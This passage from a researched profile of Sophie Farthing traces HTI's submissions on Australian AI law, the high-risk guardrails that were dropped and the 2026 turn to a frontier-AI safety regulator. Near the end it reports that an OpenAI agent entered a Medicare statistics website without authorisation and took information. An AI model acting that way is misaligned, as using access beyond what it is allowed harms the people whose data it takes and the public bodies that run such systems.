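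Farthing's part in this is uncertain. The committee quoted Santow repeatedly but not her, and HTI named only him as a witness. A University of Technology Sydney list of HTI news illustrates the item with a photo of the two sitting side by side, but this does not establish that she gave evidence or attended the hearing. When HTI staff later cited the written submission, they named only HTI as its author.

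Farthing's role in HTI's next submission, on the Digital ID Bill in early 2024, is better documented. She is the first of four named authors, with Perry, Sacher and Santow. *HTI Submission to Senate Economics Committee Digital ID Bill* (Farthing, Perry and colleagues, 2024) cited both the New South Wales paper and the submission to the earlier inquiry. HTI again urged the government to strengthen protections for privacy and other human rights.

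### Talks and advisory work

Farthing also speaks at events, but few of her remarks are on record. In September 2025 she joined a UTS panel on whether Australia could be "courageous" in regulating technology amid international uncertainty. The other speakers were Raymond Sun, a technology lawyer and software developer; Miah Hammond-Errey, a former national security official; and Louise Buckingham, head of the Arts Law Centre. Arts Law's *Can Australia be courageous in regulation of new technology* describes the panel discussing how Australia could adopt AI without increasing discrimination or mainly benefiting a small minority, but does not separate Farthing's views from those of the others.

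On 2 December 2025 she spoke at a privacy conference in Sydney with lawyers from Microsoft and the firm A&O Shearman, and a regulatory strategist from the bank UBS. According to the programme, IAPP's *What Have We Learned About AI Governance Since ChatGPT Changed the World?* (2025), they were to discuss real failures of generative AI, including bias, copyright disputes and false answers, and compare how governments in the region were responding. There seems to be no published transcript, and no talk or public comment by her from 2026 has been found.

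Her IAPP biography also lists her as a member of the AHRC's Expert Reference Group on Neurotechnology and Human Rights. Neurotechnology means devices that record or alter activity in the brain or nervous system. The biography does not give the date she joined the group or describe the advice she has given it.

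## What AI laws has she argued for, and what has Australia done?

In two submissions to the federal government about AI law, in 2023 and 2024, Farthing and her co-authors argued that Australia should enforce and repair its existing laws and also pass legislation specifically about AI. The government consulted on such a law in 2024 but did not go ahead. It now plans a different law, mainly for data centres and the companies that build the most advanced AI models, and aims to introduce it in early 2027.

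The Department of Industry, Science and Resources ran both consultations. In June 2023 it asked broadly how Australia should regulate AI and where existing law fell short. Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023) replied with six recommendations in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. By September 2024 the department had proposed ten mandatory guardrails, or legal duties, for organisations that develop or use high-risk AI. It asked how to define "high-risk", whether the ten duties were the right ones, and what kind of legislation should contain them. Farthing, Perry and colleagues (2024) made ten recommendations in *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*.

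HTI issued both documents, and as with the AHRC's final report, outsiders can't tell which ideas were Farthing's. In the second, HTI disclosed that Santow belonged to a temporary expert group advising the same department on high-risk AI.

### Existing law first

Most Australian laws are technology-neutral, meaning they apply whatever tools people use. Davis and colleagues gave the example of Trivago, a website that promised to help customers find the cheapest hotel rates. Its algorithm gave significant weight to how much booking sites paid Trivago per click, and customers overpaid by $38 million. In 2020 the Federal Court found, without needing an AI law, that Trivago had misled them, and the company had to pay $44.7 million in penalties.

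They wanted the government to first work out how current law applied to AI. It should then fill any gaps with laws that covered all technologies, and deal directly with regulators and courts where enforcement was poor. Last, it should write AI-specific rules for problems that general law could not handle. They thought facial recognition was already one of these problems.

They also asked for a stocktake of reforms that earlier reviews had proposed, including the AHRC's 2021 report, because the government had not responded to most of them. They recommended an "assurance framework" for companies, a set of checks modelled on one that New South Wales agencies had to use. Under the state's version, agencies assessed smaller projects themselves and sent those worth more than $5 million to an outside committee. HTI had an interest in both ideas, because the submission suggested that HTI could do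 the stocktake and HTI was already helping businesses to develop assurance processes.

In 2024 Farthing and colleagues took the government's plan as given, without judging its mix of general and AI-specific law, but they doubted that amending one law at a time would be enough. Separate reforms to privacy, copyright, consumer and administrative law could overlap or contradict each other, and people would remain unprotected in the meantime. Meta, for example, had told Parliament that it let European users keep their personal data out of its AI training. It did not offer Australians that choice because no Australian law required it to.

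### What counts as high-risk

The guardrails would apply only to high-risk AI, so their reach depended on how "high-risk" was defined. One option was to list settings, such as healthcare, in which all AI would count as high-risk. Farthing and colleagues asked the department to imagine a hospital tool that manages stationery, and a supermarket tool that matches shoppers' faces to their social media profiles without permission. A list that included hospitals but not supermarkets would cover the stationery tool and miss the face-matching tool.

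They preferred a matrix of factors, including the setting and the likely effects on human rights, health, safety and finances, on groups of people, and on society and democracy. An assessor would also consider whether the system had a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, what benefits it offered, and how severe, widespread and likely each effect was.

In 2023 Davis and colleagues wanted to tie "risk" to legally protected rights, including consumer, employment and property rights. The 2024 submission put human rights at the centre and pointed to a definition of them that Parliament had adopted in 2011. Courts and other bodies had spent decades interpreting those rights. They weighed most of them against other interests by considering whether a restriction had a legitimate purpose, whether it was likely to achieve that purpose, and whether a less restrictive measure would work.

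Including benefits in the matrix is questionable, because the good a tool does may justify allowing it but hardly justifies excusing it from testing. Companies would also assess their own systems, at least initially. Farthing and colleagues wanted companies to be able to ask a regulator to check the result, and suggested that the check could be compulsory in some settings, such as weapons. Where it was voluntary, a company trying to avoid the guardrails would have little reason to ask for it.

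They opposed a blanket exemption for defence and security agencies. The agencies would instead have to justify each exception to an independent decision-maker, much as police apply for a warrant. They also wanted a minister to be able to ban a technology that unjustifiably restricted human rights. HTI had not reached a conclusion on general-purpose AI, which includes the models behind chatbots.

### An AI Act and someone to enforce it

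Davis and colleagues proposed a fairly modest Act in 2023. It would define key terms, give the minister power to make and update detailed rules, and establish an AI Commissioner. They thought Australians should have protection equivalent to that in the European Union's draft AI Act, but they did not want Australia to copy that law.

The commissioner would have almost the same advisory role as the AI Safety Commissioner proposed in the AHRC's 2021 report. The submission acknowledged that two of its three authors had been responsible for that recommendation.

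The 2024 consultation offered three models: amend existing laws separately, pass a framework Act that other laws would put into practice, or pass a stand-alone AI Act. Farthing and colleagues thought either of the last two could work. If the government chose a stand-alone Act, they wanted it to be closer to Canada's draft law than to the EU's, because Canada's was simpler. But they suggested using the EU's definition of AI, so that companies working in several countries would not face a new one.

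The main change from 2023 was in enforcement. The first submission listed penalties as a possible regulatory tool, but the Act it proposed would mainly have provided definitions, advice and rule-making power. The second supported an Act with binding duties and a regulator that could order a company to fix a problem or pay a penalty. The regulator could be a new body, an existing one such as the privacy regulator, several regulators working in their own sectors, or an industry ombudsman. Farthing and colleagues did not choose between these options. They no longer recommended an AI Commissioner, and mentioned a similar body only as one possible source of help for small businesses. The change probably partly reflects the government's questions, which by 2024 were about duties it had already drafted.

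### A job application under the 2024 proposals

If a retailer bought software that scores job applications and automatically rejects the lowest-scoring ones, the guardrails would probably apply, because employment is one of the settings that suggest high risk and a rejection can significantly affect someone's life. They probably would not apply to software that only booked interview rooms.

The software company would test the product before selling it and tell the retailer where the training data came from. The retailer could rely on those tests if it used the software as intended. If it altered the software significantly or used it for something else, it would have to run its own tests. The retailer would also have to make reasonable efforts to check that the software company had obtained the data lawfully.

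Both companies would manage the system's risks, publish how they governed it, and keep records that outsiders could inspect. The retailer would train its staff and make sure the people overseeing the software understood it well enough to catch mistakes. Farthing and colleagues added a plan for retiring the system safely, including what would happen to applicants' data. They wanted government agencies to consult the people their AI might affect, and asked the government to consider a similar duty for companies.

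An outside auditor would certify that the companies had complied. The submission cited New York City as a warning. The city passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of hiring algorithms for bias, but companies had sidestepped the requirements and failed to publish audits with poor results. Farthing and her colleagues conceded that no Australian industry had much experience of auditing AI, and that there was no single accepted method anywhere.

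The retailer would tell a rejected applicant that it had used AI and how she could ask a person to review the decision. She could also get an explanation. If she thought the software had discriminated against her, she could sue under existing discrimination law and use the retailer's failure to follow the guardrails to support her case. Lawyers call this a "piggy-back" provision, and the submission modelled it on Victoria's human rights charter. The submission also repeated the AHRC's presumption of liability, so the retailer would be presumed liable for the rejection unless it could show that someone else, such as the software company, was responsible.

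The applicant could not sue just because the retailer had missed a guardrail. Farthing and colleagues had reservations about allowing such lawsuits, because a company can skip a required step without harming anyone. They also thought companies should only have to take "reasonable steps" to comply. These limits seem fair to employers, but they would leave some applicants with little remedy. If the software was simply inaccurate and she had no other legal claim, she would have to rely on the retailer's own review or hope that a regulator took an interest.

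### The case for doing less

Mary-Anne Williams, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wanted Australia to "stop all efforts" to regulate AI, according to InnovationAus' *‘Out of our depth’*. She told a panel at the South by Southwest Sydney festival that Australia was not a leader in the technology and had not invested in it. She thought it was too early to understand how AI would affect society.

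The 2023 submission proposed creating a commissioner to provide the needed expertise. Davis and colleagues also argued that unclear law discourages responsible companies, and that Australian businesses selling AI products in Europe have to follow some European rules anyway. Some of their other arguments were weaker. They claimed that "centuries of evidence" showed good regulation could foster innovation, but cited none of it. They also cited a survey in which only about a third of Australians were willing to trust AI systems, but this does not show that new laws would increase trust.

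The 2024 submission's own doubts about auditing partly support Williams, because a regulator can't easily enforce a rule if nobody agrees on how to check compliance. But even if Parliament did nothing, companies would still face cases like Trivago's under existing law, with less guidance on what that law required.

Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, doubted that Australia needed technology-specific law. HTI's staff mostly agreed, at least as a starting point. But they went further, partly because several companies may contribute to an AI system and it can be hard to tell which of them is liable. Farthing and colleagues noted, for instance, that it was unclear how consumer law's defences would apply to an AI product that became defective only after its sale.

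A Senate committee took the opposite view in November 2024 and recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI across the economy. Its members from the Coalition, the conservative opposition, dissented. They did not want regulation to hinder jobs and productivity, and they rejected the idea that all AI affecting people at work should automatically count as high-risk. The matrix in the 2024 submission partly meets that objection, because a workplace setting would count towards a high-risk rating without deciding it. According to the Australian Government's (2026) response to the inquiry, the Coalition senators commented on all 13 recommendations but proposed no alternatives.

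### How the guardrails fell away

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended against mandatory guardrails for AI. It preferred existing technology-neutral laws because it feared that new rules would discourage innovation, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. The Human Technology Institute (HTI) replied in September with a submission calling for proportionate attention to both the opportunities and the harms. In its summaries, HTI does not say who wrote that submission or its February 2026 submission on workplace software in New South Wales. Both positions are therefore HTI's, and Farthing's part in them is unknown.

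In November 2025 the government announced an AI Safety Institute, which received $29.8 million over four years to test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators. The Human Technology Institute (2025) welcomed it in a statement that quoted Santow and Davis. Davis wanted the new body to draw on the experience of people most at risk when AI goes wrong, and to stay independent of vested interests.

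The National AI Plan, which followed on 2 December, made existing law the foundation of Australia's approach, and the ten guardrails never became law. Many of the same practices remain as voluntary advice. Farthing and colleagues had noted that the only significant difference between the government's 2024 Voluntary AI Safety Standard and the proposed guardrails was that the standard asked organisations to consult the people affected.

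Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, defended this approach in his 2026 *Keynote speech to the HTI Symposium on Regulatory Certainty for AI Adoption*. He argued that a central AI authority would duplicate the work of existing regulators or tempt them to leave AI to someone else. He also thought a single AI Act could be out of date as soon as Parliament passed it.

HTI had anticipated both problems in its earlier submissions. The framework Act proposed in 2023 would have let a minister update detailed rules without going back to Parliament, and one of the 2024 options was for existing regulators to enforce the guardrails in their own sectors. Charlton's argument is stronger against a detailed, centralised law than against either of these approaches.

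The Australian Government formally responded to the Senate committee in March 2026, about 16 months after the committee reported. The government again relied on existing law and said the AI Safety Institute "will not be a regulator". It was still developing a separate legal framework, recommended by the Robodebt royal commission, for automated decisions by its own agencies.

### The change of direction in 2026

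Four months later the government changed course. In a speech on 15 July, *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI and set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate them. He spent much of the speech on artists' control over the use of their work and on data centres, which would have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. He did not want to legislate for every possible risk.

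Lorraine Finlay, who holds Santow's old post of Human Rights Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Government’s artificial intelligence regulation needs human rights at the centre* but objected that human rights were missing from it. She wanted the government to ask who bears the risks of AI and whether people can understand and challenge decisions about them. Farthing had worked on these questions at the AHRC.

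A security incident then pushed the government further. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that can carry out tasks on its own, had got into a Medicare statistics website and taken information without authorisation. So (2026) reports in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* that OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a general public inbox. Albanese called the direct consequences minor but the incident unacceptable.

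On 10 November he announced an AI safety regulator. Companies would have to keep their models secure throughout development and use, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks, allow independent assessments, report cybersecurity incidents and adapt as the standards changed. The rules would apply to all companies offering frontier AI (the most advanced models) in Australia, according to McGuirk (2026) in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal*. The government had not yet set the penalties. The AI Safety Institute would assess the models, and the new regulator would enforce the rules.

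This regulator would be stronger than the commissioner HTI proposed in 2023, who would mainly have given advice. The government may also go further on criminal law than Farthing and her colleagues, who in 2024 thought criminal penalties too harsh except in very serious cases where a company defied a regulator or a court. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, including one to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their AI from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

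The new standards are strongest on general-purpose AI, on which the 2024 submission had no settled view, and so far they leave out most of what the submission covered in detail. According to *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026), the first proposals, in a September consultation paper, dealt with data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for training frontier models. They would not require the retailer to test its hiring software or let the rejected applicant ask for a human review.

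The applicant may get some help from a duty to disclose automated decisions in privacy policies, which starts on 10 December 2026, if the retailer is large enough for the Privacy Act to cover it. Neely notes that, under the privacy regulator's guidance, this duty applies even if a person checks the output. The applicant would still have to rely on older laws, such as anti-discrimination law, to challenge the rejection itself.
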